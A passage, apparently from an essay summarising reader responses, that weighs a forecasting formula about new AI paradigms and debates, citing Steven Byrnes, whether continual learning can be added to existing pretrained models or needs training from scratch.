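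Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes a new paradigm will eventually come, since P approaches 100% as *t* grows, and Alexander also needs that paradigm to supply the missing ability. If only half of new paradigms would do that, the 25% falls to about 12%. This is still too high to ignore, so Alexander's main point holds, but the figures are not very reliable.

The most substantial objection is that a new paradigm may not be able to build on models from the old one. Several readers cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Today's models can use what they read during a task, but their parameters normally stay fixed. One reader understood Byrnes to mean that developers can't use reinforcement learning to turn a model that learned by imitating text into a continual learner, and would have to train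 a continual learner differently from the start.

Another reader replied that Byrnes's article makes a narrower claim. It leaves open whether developers could add real continual learning by modifying the later stages of training, although Byrnes personally believes they could not. This reader suspected that the obstacle was mainly economic, because companies replace their models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version.

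The dispute matters because both earlier shifts kept most of what came before. A dual-core chip ran old programs, and OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the pretrained model it already had. Customers had to give up more to switch to Itanium, and most of them didn't switch. If continual learning can be added to existing models, Alexander's picture of progress resuming where it left off is plausible. If it can't, companies would still have their chips, data centres and collections of text, but they would have to rebuild their current models' abilities by a new method, and nobody knows how long that would take.
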